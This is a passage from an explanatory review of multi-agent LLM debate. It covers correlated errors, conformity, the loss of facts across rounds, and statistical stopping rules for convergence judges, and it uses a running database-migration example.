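Some systems give every agent the same underlying model and vary only the role in the prompt. The closest evidence on these systems comes from repeated sampling, which means asking one model the same question many times and counting the answers. In Ding's main experiment, 53 people drew 50 answers per question. On GPQA, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples about three-quarters of the time, and 48% of those answers were wrong. Its overall error rate was 52%, so high agreement made an answer only slightly more likely to be correct.

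Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed Ding's data to ask why samples agree on wrong answers. They looked only at runs in which the most common answer was wrong, and divided the average share of samples giving that answer by a reference value:

Γ = (average share for the wrong winner) ÷ ((1 − p) ÷ (C − 1))

Here p is the accuracy of a single sample and C is the number of possible answers. For GPT-4.1 on GPQA, p is 0.474 and C is 4, so the reference value is 0.175. Γ was 4.94, so when a wrong answer won, about 87% of the samples had given that answer.

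Zhang and colleagues then simulated independent samples, keeping the model's accuracy on each question fixed. In the simplest version, wrong votes were spread evenly across the wrong options, and a wrong answer that won the vote got only about 38% of the samples. A more detailed version also fixed how often the model chose each wrong answer to that question. They estimated these frequencies from other runs of the same question, to avoid using a run to predict itself. In this version, a wrong answer that won got about 79% of the samples.

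So a stable preference for one wrong answer explains most of the agreement in this case. Zhang and colleagues call the fraction of agreement explained this way "mechanical coverage". They calculated it for GPQA and for AIME, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999.

| Models | Coverage on GPQA | Coverage on AIME |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 family | 0.81 to 0.93 | 0.59 to 0.78 |
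| Five open-weight models | 1.00 to 1.01 | 1.01 to 1.06 |

Values slightly above 1 come from estimating the preferences with only a few runs. Independent samples with a fixed preference therefore reproduce all of the agreement on wrong answers for the open-weight models, but leave 22% to 41% of it unexplained for GPT-4.1 on AIME.

The unexplained agreement among GPT-4.1's samples could come from a further source of error in the model family, from how the data were collected, or from both. The GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 students who each wrote their own prompts, and nobody recorded the exact version of the model. Zhang and colleagues collected the open-weight answers themselves, with one fixed procedure. If different prompts pushed GPT-4.1 towards different wrong answers, the samples within a run would agree more than the average preference predicts. When Zhang and colleagues let the simulated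 preferences vary from run to run, the simulation produced even more agreement on AIME than the real data.

The study doesn't show where the preferences come from, and shared training data remains a possible cause. The origin makes little difference for a system that runs three copies of one model. If the model answers "safe" 85% of the time for a particular migration, three copies answering separately will all say "safe" 61% of the time, whether or not the migration is safe.

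Agreement still contains some information. Zhang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.85 for agreement as a signal of correctness, better than chance but far from perfect. Between 42% and 83% of the high-agreement answers were right, depending on the model and benchmark. Those figures come from sampling the same model repeatedly. They could be higher for agents that run on different models, or lower for agents that have already talked to one another.

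### Eight models reviewing the same papers

Exam questions come with a list of possible answers, or at least have a definite answer. But a migration reviewer, like a reviewer of a scientific paper, has to notice problems that nobody has pointed out.

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., December 2026) compared reviews by eight models from different families with the original human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other humans' scores did. But a panel of all eight was only as good at scoring papers as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. The eight reviews combined still missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

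The errors also persisted through the later stages, when the models read rebuttals, discussed the papers and made a decision. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) reports that nine models acting as decision-makers unanimously opposed the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, but on only 5.8% when they read the human reviews. The models' agreement could not have served as a warning in any of these cases. Part of the gap is unsurprising, because the conferences had the human reviews when they made their decisions.

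Human judgment is an imperfect standard here. Conferences reject good papers, and the main count of missed weaknesses did not account for valid problems that only the models found. The study is therefore better evidence that models resemble one another than that they are wrong whenever they differ from people.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also found that models resemble one another. On papers from Nature-family journals, two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An AI and a human overlapped much less than two AIs did, so replacing one human with one AI hardly reduced the panel's variety. For a team that already has three model agents, a human reviewer would probably add more variety than a fourth model.

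Models do not all miss the same errors, however. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, while all of them together caught 93. That is a good reason to run several reviewers and read everything they flag, although Litvak did not count false alarms. But a team gets this benefit by acting on a problem that any one reviewer finds. If a system waits for the reviewers to converge, they could drop an objection that only one of them raised.

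All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of inserting a mistake. The migration debate also has omissions, since nobody has checked the billing job or tried to restore the backup. If models are collectively worse at noticing omissions than inserted mistakes, several could approve the migration without any of them noticing that these checks are missing.

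### When agreement between different models is useful

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, are more optimistic about agreement. In their system, two different models first answer a question independently. If the answers match, the system returns that answer. If they differ, the models debate, and if the debate stalls, additional agents vote. Liu and colleagues report that when the pair reached consensus, usually within one round, the answer was right more than 75% of the time. They call consensus between different models an efficient indicator of reliability.

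Whether 75% is impressive depends on how well the models do alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, the pair in the main comparison, were right 91% and 88% of the time on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, so 75% would be worse than either model alone. On GPQA they were right only 49% and 43% of the time, so 75% would be a large gain.

Agreement can help even when models share errors, as a rough calculation for GPQA shows. If the two models erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, their matching answers would be right 68% of the time. If they instead chose the same wrong option in 60% of their joint errors, as the model pairs in Kim and colleagues' study did on HELM, their matching answers would be right 55% of the time. These figures exceed the better model's accuracy alone by 19 and 6 points respectively. On a yes-or-no question with the same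 accuracies, matching answers would be right only 42% of the time, because two wrong models would always give the same answer.

Agreement is therefore most useful when the models answer before they see each other's work, when each is usually right on that kind of question, and when there are many possible wrong answers. In HCP-MAD's first step, the models answer separately and, on most of its benchmarks, are usually right. The judge that produces a convergence score, by contrast, usually reads positions that the agents have already revised in response to one another. The migration vote also allows only one wrong answer, because the agents choose between "safe" and "unsafe".

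The consequences of a mistake also matter. HCP-MAD uses agreement mainly to avoid unnecessary debate, which is a sensible tradeoff over six benchmarks. Ding found something similar in a simulation of repeated sampling. Stopping once the samples agreed used 60% fewer of them on average and left the error rate of the majority answer unchanged at 60%. Agreement was therefore a good reason to stop sampling, even though it gave no reason to trust the answer.

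In the migration example, the error limits for skipping the engineer's check were 50% on the test copy and 0.5% on the live database. Three unanimous agents who are each right 80% of the time meet the first limit in every row of the table above. They miss the second even when they are fully independent, with an error rate of 1.5%. A fourth independent agent would lower the rate to 0.4%. But if the agents shared one draw a tenth of the time, the rate would stay above 4.5% no matter how many agents were added. The company would do better to have someone read the billing job's code.

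## How discussion produces agreement without new evidence

Agents can also start with different answers and come to agree, as they did in the migration debate. The application agent withdrew its objection after reading the other two replies, although nobody had looked at the billing job's code. It may have deferred to the two agents that said "safe", guessed that they knew more than they had written, or dropped the billing job while summarising the discussion. It may also have changed its answer independently of the other agents. The judge could return a convergence score of 0.9 in all of these cases.

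### Answers that would have changed anyway

A model may answer the same question differently the second time, so some answer changes in a debate would have happened without the debate. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how many. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and disagreed on about a fifth of them. Each agent then answered those questions again under three separate conditions, starting each time from its original answer.

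| What the agent saw before answering again | Agents that changed their answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the other agents | 37.0% |
| The other agents' answers | 46.9% |
| The other agents' answers and reasoning | 50.6% |

Agents that saw only the others' answers changed their own 2,436 times. In 55.1% of these cases, the same agent also changed its answer when it saw nothing from the others. In another 39.4%, the agent kept its answer when alone but adopted a peer's answer after seeing it, which Hao and colleagues call strict conformity. A study that compared only the first and second rounds would have attributed all 2,436 changes to the discussion.

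The 55.1% reflects the effect of the prompt as well as chance, because asking a model to reconsider encourages it to change its answer. On GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. The split could also be off in either direction, because an agent that would have changed anyway may still have taken its new answer from a peer, and an agent that kept its answer in one solo attempt might have changed it in another.

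How often a model changes its answers when reconsidering alone varies widely between models. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed only 48% when it could see the other agents' answers, so seeing them seems to have made it less likely to change its own. A team therefore has to measure the baseline rate for its own models and prompts.

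In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, discussion improved the group's accuracy no more than reconsidering alone did. The majority answer was right 76.2% of the time in the first round, and 77.4% after either reconsideration alone or an exchange of full reasoning. Compared with reconsideration, the exchange corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens (the word fragments that models process).

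*Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) found a similar pattern over several rounds. A single round of debate removed almost all disagreement, and by the third round every wrong decision was unanimous, so no agreement threshold could have caught those errors. Most of this convergence came from agents reconsidering their answers and aligning with the answers they were shown, and the arguments added little. An extra verification vote corrected some errors when held before the debate but none when held after, because it relied on disagreement.

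### Majorities, repetition and reasons

When other agents influence an answer, their number matters a great deal. Hao and colleagues took 250 cases in which GPT-4o was wrong and kept its answer when reconsidering alone. They then showed it four peer answers without reasoning and varied how many were correct.

| Correct answers among the four peers | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
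| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer rarely helped against three wrong ones. In the migration debate, the application agent was in the same position because it was the only one to mention the billing job.

Much of this influence may come from repetition, even without a majority of distinct agents. Hu and Qu (2026), in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, tested six small open-weight models on questions they had first answered correctly. Before asking again, they inserted six lines asserting the model's most plausible wrong answer. With no speaker named, the models switched to a wrong answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 10.3% when only asked to double-check. Labelling the lines "Person 1", "Person 2" and so on lowered the rate to 57.4%, while attributing them to a panel of expert professors raised it to 79.4%. Repeating a correct answer fixed 63.1% of initially wrong answers.

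A debate prompt repeats answers in much the same way, since each agent receives the others' positions every round. If two agents repeat a line from the old documentation, the third sees the claim twice even though it has only one source. The expert result also suggests that role names such as "security reviewer" could make a claim more persuasive without adding evidence, though Hu and Qu did not test a debate.

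Larger models also conform. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found conformity in every frontier model it tested, and the models mostly moved towards answers close to their own. Ten other participants often had no more effect than five. The operations agent's position, "safe if the backup works", is close to "safe", so an agent may drop a condition like this more readily than an outright objection.

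A false explanation can also make models more likely to adopt a peer's wrong answer. In another test, Hao and colleagues used questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead and gave three models a wrong answer from one peer. With the answer alone, GPT-4o adopted it 64% of the time, Qwen3-Plus 23% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 20%. With a plausible but false explanation, the rates rose to 87%, 54% and 37%. When the explanation was generic text that solved nothing, GPT-4o still adopted the answer 78% of the time, but DeepSeek's rate fell to 12%. So at least one model's response depended to some extent on whether the explanation contained an argument, although a specific false argument still misled it.

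### Phantom-Bench

Agents may also respond to what they think the others believe. *Phantom Consensus* (Sheshanarayana, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies this with Phantom-Bench, a benchmark of 480 scenarios about financial compliance, content moderation, fair hiring, healthcare privacy and workplace safety. In each, four copies of a model choose whether to proceed, block the case, or defer it for review. One choice is factually correct, and another is the "phantom target", a plausible mistake that the agents' supposed colleagues appear to favour.

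In one scenario, a bank must decide on a $5 million transfer that passes through several new anonymous wallets. The client's paperwork is complete but its explanation is vague, so the correct choice is to defer. The agents read comments that implicitly favor proceeding, such as claims that the client has "checked the boxes" on paperwork and that unusual patterns are natural in such a new field.

Sheshanarayana and colleagues scripted these comments in advance and attributed them to the other agents. Phantom-Bench therefore tests how agents react to misleading remarks, but not how often agents make such remarks in a real debate.

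Each model answered under five conditions:

- alone, with only the facts of the case;
- with the ambiguous comments, after which each agent also estimated what the others privately believed;
- with the same comments plus the decisions the other three agents had made alone;
- with neutral comments that favoured no option;
- with a statement that a majority of the other agents supported the phantom target.

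The table shows the percentage of correct decisions in each condition. The last column gives the percentage of scenarios in which at least three of the four agents were right on their own but at most one was right after reading the ambiguous comments.

| Model | Alone | Neutral comments | Ambiguous comments | Stated majority | Private decisions shown | Right alone, wrong in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
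| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 77.6 | 75.2 | 61.2 | 65.5 | 78.2 | 15.4 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.3 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 70.0 | 78.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 78.7 | 74.9 | 66.0 | 66.3 | 78.7 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 73.1 | 77.1 | 42.1 | 49.0 | 72.5 | 43.3 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80.1 | 81.1 | 57.9 | 63.4 | 80.4 | 22.9 |
| Phi-4 | 76.0 | 79.2 | 59.3 | 62.1 | 75.3 | 17.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 63.7 | 68.0 | 47.0 | 33.1 | 62.0 | 31.0 |
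| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8 | 57.2 | 59.8 | 34.6 | 56.1 | 13.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 77.0 | 72.8 | 29.2 | 26.1 | 77.1 | 47.3 |

Ambiguous comments made all nine models less accurate than they were alone. Qwen-2.5-7B had the largest drop, 47.8 percentage points, and went from a correct private majority to a public failure in 47.3% of scenarios. Neutral comments did much less harm, except to Llama-3.1-8B, so for most models the content of the comments mattered more than their presence. In six of the nine models, ambiguous comments did more harm than a plain statement that the majority favoured the wrong option.

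It is less clear whether the agents failed because they misjudged one another. Their estimates of what the others believed were wrong 56% to 77% of the time, but Qwen-2.5-7B had the lowest rate of such errors and by far the largest drop in accuracy. The prompt also told agents to base their estimates only on the comments, which were designed to mislead, so a wrong estimate could be a sensible reading of the comments. And since the comments discuss the case, they may simply have persuaded the agents. Sheshanarayana and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate these causes.

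Showing agents the others' private decisions repaired many of the failures, even though nobody told them the correct answer. Among agents that had been right alone and wrong after the comments, between 62% and 100% returned to the correct decision, depending on the model. Accuracy came back to within two points of its solo level for every model except Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy fell from 59.8% to 56.1%. The private decisions were mostly right, so the agents may have recovered by following a better majority. No model did noticeably better than it had alone, so the exchange gained nothing over collecting the private decisions at the start.

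### Two groups with the same transcript

A judge that reads only the transcript also has to guess what the agents privately concluded. Suppose two groups of three agents discuss the migration and produce identical transcripts. In group A, all three agents think the migration is safe. In group B, only the script agent thinks so, and the other two have doubts but go along because they take their colleagues' remarks as approval.

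The judge receives the same text in both cases, so it must score them alike. Its output may vary from one run to the next, but only at random:

P(score | transcript, private judgments) = P(score | transcript)

If the judge gives group A 0.9, it will tend to give group B 0.9 as well.

A more capable judge would face the same limit. Suppose 100 debates produce this transcript, 60 of them like group A and 40 like group B. A judge that treats every debate as real agreement is wrong 40 times, and no other rule based on the transcript can be expected to do better. A score of 0.6 for every debate would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not identify which 40 were like group B.

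Real transcripts rarely match word for word, and a doubtful agent may hedge in a way that a good judge would notice. But a judge that reads only the transcript can't detect doubts that leave no trace in the text, and there is some evidence that such doubts exist. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined the activations (internal numerical states) of agents that had given in to a unanimous majority. In three of four models, the agents still represented the premise behind their original answer.

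*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) created a gap between private and public views by instructing simulated agents to hold one. In each group of 20, 16 agents were given a private objection to a policy, told that they wanted to fit in, and given a hint that they were in the minority. Depending on the model, 64% to 94% of these objectors were neutral or supportive in public. Without the hint and the instruction to fit in, 52% to 92% were still neutral or supportive. When one participant openly objected and asked whether anyone else agreed, opposition rose sharply in at most 26% of scenarios for seven of the eight models. Because the objections were assigned, the study shows that such groups can exist but doesn't measure how common they are when agents form their own views.

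Recording each agent's answer before the discussion lets a judge or a few lines of code distinguish groups by the views their agents held at the start. Group A's record has three votes for running the migration, and group B's has one. In a debate where all agents answer the first round separately, these answers already exist, and the system only has to save them with their conditions and reasons. If the agents speak in turn, every agent after the first reads another agent's view before answering, so the system needs an extra call to each agent before the discussion starts.

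The system can report how many agents agreed at the start as well as at the end, and check whether a new fact explains each change. A change can be an improvement even without one. In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, strict conformity corrected 349 answers and spoiled 295, while another 316 moved from one wrong answer to another. But if an agent dropped its objection when no new fact had appeared, an engineer knows to examine that change.

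A recorded answer is only one sample from the model. On GPQA, two identical first-round calls to GPT-4o gave different answers 22% of the time, so asking each agent more than once may be worthwhile. Recorded answers also cannot reveal an error that all the agents shared from the start.

Agents' views can continue to diverge after the first round. The prompts in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) ask each agent for a private and a public answer in every discussion round, and tell it that nobody else will see the private one. The private answers could reveal an agent that goes along in public but still disagrees. They would not replace the first record, because by then the agent has read the others' answers.

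### Facts that disappear between rounds

Agents can also come to agree because the facts that divided them drop out of the discussion. Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, tracked individual facts through debates on 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit and 1,044 news issues. GPT-5 broke each case into short factual statements and marked a statement as critical if omitting it could change the judgment. Each agent received some of the facts and a starting position of yes or no. The agents then talked for three rounds, and a model checked which facts still appeared in their replies.

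Before the discussion, the agents' replies contained nearly all of the critical facts. After three rounds, the share of these facts missing from every agent's reply ranged from 22% for Qwen 3.5 on the moral dilemmas to about 72% for GPT-4.1 on news. In a control without interaction, GPT-4.1 lost 19.2% of the critical facts on news issues over three rounds, compared with 67.8% when every agent read every other agent's replies. So most of the loss came from the exchange.

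The agents' positions also moved closer together. Wan and colleagues measured this with stance entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of agents taking each side, so H is largest when they are evenly split and zero when they all agree. For GPT-4.1, H fell steadily from round to round. The final majority matched the underlying model's answer when asked directly in 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and set-up. Since the agents started with assigned positions, part of the convergence may just be a return to the model's usual answer.

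A good summary also drops facts, so Wan and colleagues had GPT-5 judge whether the remaining facts would give a misleading picture of the case. After the first round, the facts that at least one agent still mentioned were misleading in 31% of the moral dilemmas and 34% of the news issues. After the third round, they were misleading in 65% and 58%. These results depend on GPT-5's judgment, and human annotators agreed only moderately about which facts were critical. But the trend is a problem for a judge that reads only the latest positions, because its score can rise as the material it reads becomes less complete.

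Telling agents to be stubborn kept their positions further apart but hardly changed how many facts they retained. Mixing three model families helped more. After three rounds on the news issues, these groups retained 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a mix of three GPT models. Wan and colleagues suggest keeping a shared list of the evidence, and the answers recorded before discussion could supply its first entries. The migration system could then treat the debate as unsettled until an agent had dealt with the billing job and the backup.

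### Premature consensus in failed debates

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks in areas including medicine, finance, ethics and programming, and studied the 3,211 multi-round debates that ended with a wrong answer. Language models summarised the transcripts and helped build a taxonomy of errors, in which one debate can have several labels. Premature consensus, where agents settle on an answer too early, appeared in 1,913 of these debates (59.6%). The only more common error, found in 1,993 debates (62.1%), was that agents kept a wrong framing of the problem even after a correction.

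Engineers cannot use these figures to estimate how often premature consensus leads to failure, because all 3,211 debates had failed. Pitre and colleagues therefore also labelled 500 successful debates. After adjustment for the mix of tasks, premature consensus appeared in 20% of the successes and 71% of the failures. But the labelling model was given the outcome only for the failed debates, which may have widened the gap.

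A smaller sample from the same study suggests that it did. The sample contained 152 pairs of debates on the same question, one ending correctly and one incorrectly. The labelling model, which had access to neither the outcome nor the right answer, labelled 134 of the 304 debates as premature consensus, split almost evenly between correct and incorrect ones. Agents that agree too early are often right, particularly on easy questions, so early agreement alone may be a poor warning of error.

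The study's counts of how majorities changed do not rely on such labels. The final answer was right 91% of the time when the first-round majority was right, but only 34% of the time when that majority was wrong. An initially correct minority changed the final answer in 5.8% of all debates and failed to do so in 13.5%.

New evidence made more difference than more agents did. On two sets of questions that require combining facts from several documents, access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Expanding the group from three agents to seven had no significant effect. The migration team would probably gain more by giving its three agents access to the billing job's code than by adding four agents without it.

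### Agents that keep disagreeing

Discussion doesn't always produce agreement. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, asked three agents to set priorities for an outpatient clinic. The agents represented patient intake, the medical provider and the scheduler. Each used a 1-to-9 scale to rate the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime, then revised its ratings over three rounds. In one version the agents exchanged only their ratings, and in another they also exchanged arguments. All three used the same small model, Qwen3.5-4B.

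Boresta and colleagues converted each agent's ratings into weights that add up to 1 and measured the typical distance from the group's average.

| What the agents knew about the clinic | Before discussion | After exchanging ratings | After exchanging arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Patients were waiting a long time | 0.047 | 0.041 | 0.047 |
| Heavy overtime was likely | 0.022 | 0.045 | 0.043 |

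The agents moved closer together when they had no information about the clinic. Their disagreement hardly changed when they knew patients were waiting a long time, and it roughly doubled when heavy overtime was likely.

The disagreement that remained no longer reflected the agents' roles. Before discussion, in all 12 combinations of agent and clinic condition, the agent gave more weight than the others did to the concern its role was meant to represent. After the agents exchanged ratings, this was clearly true in only three combinations and clearly reversed in six. After they exchanged arguments, it was clearly true in one and reversed in three. The role instructions stayed the same throughout.

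In the later rounds of argument, 96% of valid replies cited another agent's argument. But when waiting times were high, only 9% of valid replies cited the waiting time.

The study covers one small model and ten invented clinics, so larger models may behave differently. A convergence judge could correctly give these agents a low score, and an engineer might then assume that the intake agent was still defending the patients' interests. To check, the engineer would have to compare the agent's current ratings with those it gave before the discussion.

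## Using the score to decide when to stop

If a system uses its stopping rule only to save compute, stopping too early may slightly reduce accuracy. But in the migration example, a single misleading score can lead the system to change a live database.

### Repeated looks at a fixed threshold

With a fixed threshold of 0.85, every extra round gives the judge another chance to end the debate by mistake. Under the rubric above, the first migration debate deserves 0.75. Suppose the judge is right on average but has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.06. A single score then reaches 0.85 about 5% of the time. If the agents repeat their positions for eight rounds and the judge's errors are independent, the probability of at least one false crossing is

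1 − 0.95⁸ = 0.34

Medical researchers face the same problem if they check a clinical trial every few weeks and stop as soon as the drug appears to work.

The 34% figure depends on the errors being independent. A judge that reads nearly the same text each round will probably repeat much of its error, which would keep the overall risk closer to 5%. The overall risk cannot exceed 40%, the sum of the eight separate risks, however the errors are related.

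To keep the overall risk at 5% over eight independent looks, the risk at each look can be at most 0.64%. In this example, that requires raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90. Wang and colleagues, whose system decides whether to act or defer to a human, divide part of their error allowance across the rounds for the same reason.

The final score is also too high on average, because the rule stops the debate when a score is high. The false crossings in this example would average about 0.87, although the correct score is 0.75. If the log keeps every round's score, an engineer can see that the last one was unusual.

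### Stopping when the score settles

Another rule stops the debate when the score has barely changed since the previous round, for example by no more than 0.05. If the agents have stopped changing their positions, another round will probably achieve little. Unlike a threshold, this rule can also end a debate in which the agents are stuck in disagreement.

*Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) tested a version of this idea on loops in which, for example, one agent writes a draft and another criticises it. Its stopping rule compares the embeddings of successive drafts and ends the loop when their meaning no longer changes. On 60 test questions, this used 38% fewer tokens than running to a fixed limit, with no detectable loss of quality. A version that also had a judge rate every draft was counterproductive, because the judge calls accounted for most of its cost.

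A stable score means that the discussion has stopped changing, but the answer may still be wrong. Once the application agent has withdrawn its objection, none of the agents has a reason to mention the billing job again. Rounds three and four will look much like round two, and the judge may return 0.90 each time because the agents have stopped looking for problems.

A debate that scores 0.40 and then 0.42 has also settled. Stopping it saves compute, but the system should not run the migration with a score that low, so a stability rule needs a separate condition for acting.

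### A sequential test

A fixed threshold uses only one score at a time. If the threshold is 0.85, a single score of 0.85 ends the debate, but three scores of 0.84 in a row do not. Morandi's rule instead adds up the evidence from all rounds. It uses the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s to reach a decision from as few observations as possible.

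The test compares the hypothesis that the agents have not converged with the hypothesis that they have. It requires a curve for each, showing how often the judge would give each score if that hypothesis were true. Morandi uses beta distributions, a family of curves between 0 and 1 whose shape depends on two parameters. In the worked example, scores follow f₀ = Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37, if the agents have not converged, and f₁ = Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67, if they have.

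After each round, the test computes the log-likelihood ratio, which is the logarithm of how much more likely the score is under f₁ than under f₀. For these two curves it is

ln[f₁(s) ÷ f₀(s)] = −0.577 + 2.5 ln s − 3 ln(1 − s)

The system adds this to a running total and stops when the total reaches either of two boundaries:

upper boundary = ln((1 − β) ÷ α)

lower boundary = ln(β ÷ (1 − α))

Here α is the accepted probability of declaring consensus when the agents have not converged, and β is the accepted probability of the opposite error. With both at 0.05, the boundaries are +2.94 and −2.94. At the upper boundary, the scores so far are 19 times as likely under convergence as under non-convergence. If the total stays between the boundaries for eight rounds, the system ends the debate and returns the majority answer, marked "best-effort".

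| First score | Log-likelihood ratio | Decision after one round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | −3.93 | Stop, no consensus |
| 0.40 | −1.34 | Continue |
| 0.52 | −0.01 | Continue |
| 0.65 | +1.50 | Continue |
| 0.78 | +3.34 | Stop, consensus |
| 0.85 | +4.71 | Stop, consensus |

Morandi gives +3.50 for a score of 0.78 and says the two curves cross at about 0.55. The formula gives +3.34 and 0.52, but neither correction changes a decision in the example.

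Two rounds with moderate scores of 0.65 bring the total to 2.99, just over the upper boundary, so the test returns consensus. With a fixed threshold of 0.85, the debate would continue.

The average amount of evidence in one score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. If the agents have converged, it is

D(f₁‖f₀) = average of ln[f₁(s) ÷ f₀(s)] over scores drawn from f₁

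For the example curves the divergence is 1.99, so each round raises the total by about 2 on average if the agents have converged and lowers it by 1.84 if they have not. Wald's approximation for a converged debate gives (0.95 × 2.94 − 0.05 × 2.94) ÷ 1.99, or about 1.3 rounds. Morandi's simulation took 2.34 rounds, because the last score usually carries the total well past the boundary. If the two curves were identical, the divergence would be zero and extra rounds would provide no evidence.

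The lower boundary does not fit a debate very well. Morandi defines the first hypothesis as "agents are not converged, so one more round is justified", yet the test stops the debate when it accepts that hypothesis. Scores of 0.35 and 0.40 bring the total to −3.24 and end the debate after two rounds, even if the agents were gradually converging. Wald's test assumes that the same hypothesis is true throughout, but a debate is often meant to move the agents from disagreement to agreement.

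### Simulated results

Morandi first ran the test on simulated scores, drawing 50,000 sequences under each hypothesis. With the curves above, the test stopped after 2.38 rounds on average and identified the correct hypothesis 98.3% of the time. The simulation contained no questions or answers, so this percentage measures only how often the test was right about whether the agents had converged.

Morandi chose the parameters of the simulated curves so that the average number of rounds would match planned figures, instead of taking the curves from a real judge. The results therefore show how the test performs when the scores separate the two cases well. With more similar curves and a KL divergence of 0.70, the test needed 4.68 rounds, reached the cap in 14.2% of sequences and was right 94.6% of the time.

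Correlation between rounds also made the test less reliable. Both error rates were below 2% with independent scores, but a correlation of 0.6 between successive rounds raised them to 6.5% and 7.2%, above the 5% target.

In the same simulation, a fixed threshold of 0.85 was right 79.5% of the time and took 6.79 rounds. This comparison is somewhat unfair, because under the assumed curve, converged debates reach 0.85 in only about one round in ten. With a threshold of 0.75, the same curves imply that the rule would be right about 95% of the time. It would still take 5.4 rounds on average, mainly because it can't end an unconverged debate before the cap. The sequential test would still be faster, but it would lose most of its advantage in accuracy.

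In a simulation, a rule that stopped when the score changed by 0.05 or less was right 50.1% of the time, no better than chance. But the simulation drew each score independently from a fixed distribution, so the scores never settled and it could not test a rule that depends on settling.

### Results with real models

Morandi then ran real debates on 200 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and 200 questions from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. The baselines were a single vote among the three models without debate and a debate fixed at five rounds.

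| Benchmark | Procedure | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | One vote, no debate | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| GSM8K | Sequential test | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | One vote, no debate | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| MMLU | Sequential test | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

On GSM8K, the test stopped after one round on 98% of the questions and used 3.7 times fewer calls than the five-round debate. Its accuracy was two points lower, which is about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be chance. Stopping that early usually meant returning the same kind of three-model vote as the baseline without debate, so the two-point gap may mostly reflect the models giving slightly different answers when asked again.

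The saving also disappears compared with the single vote, which needed three calls instead of four and did at least as well. On MMLU, the sequential test used more than ten times as many calls as the vote for practically the same accuracy. Morandi acknowledges that debate brought no measurable benefit on either benchmark. Accuracy was so high that debate had little room to improve it.

The test ran to the cap on 99.5% of MMLU questions. In the calibration data, the judge's mean score was 0.95 for debates that ended in wrong answers and 0.93 for those that ended in right ones. With the fitted curves, a perfect score of 1.00 adds only about 0.07 to the total, so eight perfect scores add less than 0.6, far short of 2.94.

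Morandi interprets this as a correct indication that the judge's score cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. This is useful because a team that fits the curves first can see that they nearly coincide and avoid running eight rounds per question. With a fixed threshold of 0.85, the team would not see this problem, and most of these debates would presumably have stopped in the first round.

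### What 40 calibration questions can show

Both curves, one for wrong answers and one for right answers, came from the 40 labelled questions for each benchmark. At the accuracies in the table, the expected number of wrong answers is about two for MMLU and less than one for GSM8K. Morandi does not give the actual counts.

The GSM8K sample presumably contained at least one wrong answer, since a curve was fitted to the scores for wrong answers. One debate can supply up to eight scores, but they come from the same question and the same three agents. The fitted curve has a mean of 0.38 and a narrow spread, which one or two debates with similar scores in every round would produce. A different sample of 40 questions might have given a very different curve.

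The 50 to 100 debates that Morandi recommends may be enough to describe the scores of right answers, but not of wrong ones if the agents rarely make mistakes. Collecting 30 wrong answers would take about 500 questions at a 6% error rate and 3,000 at 1%.

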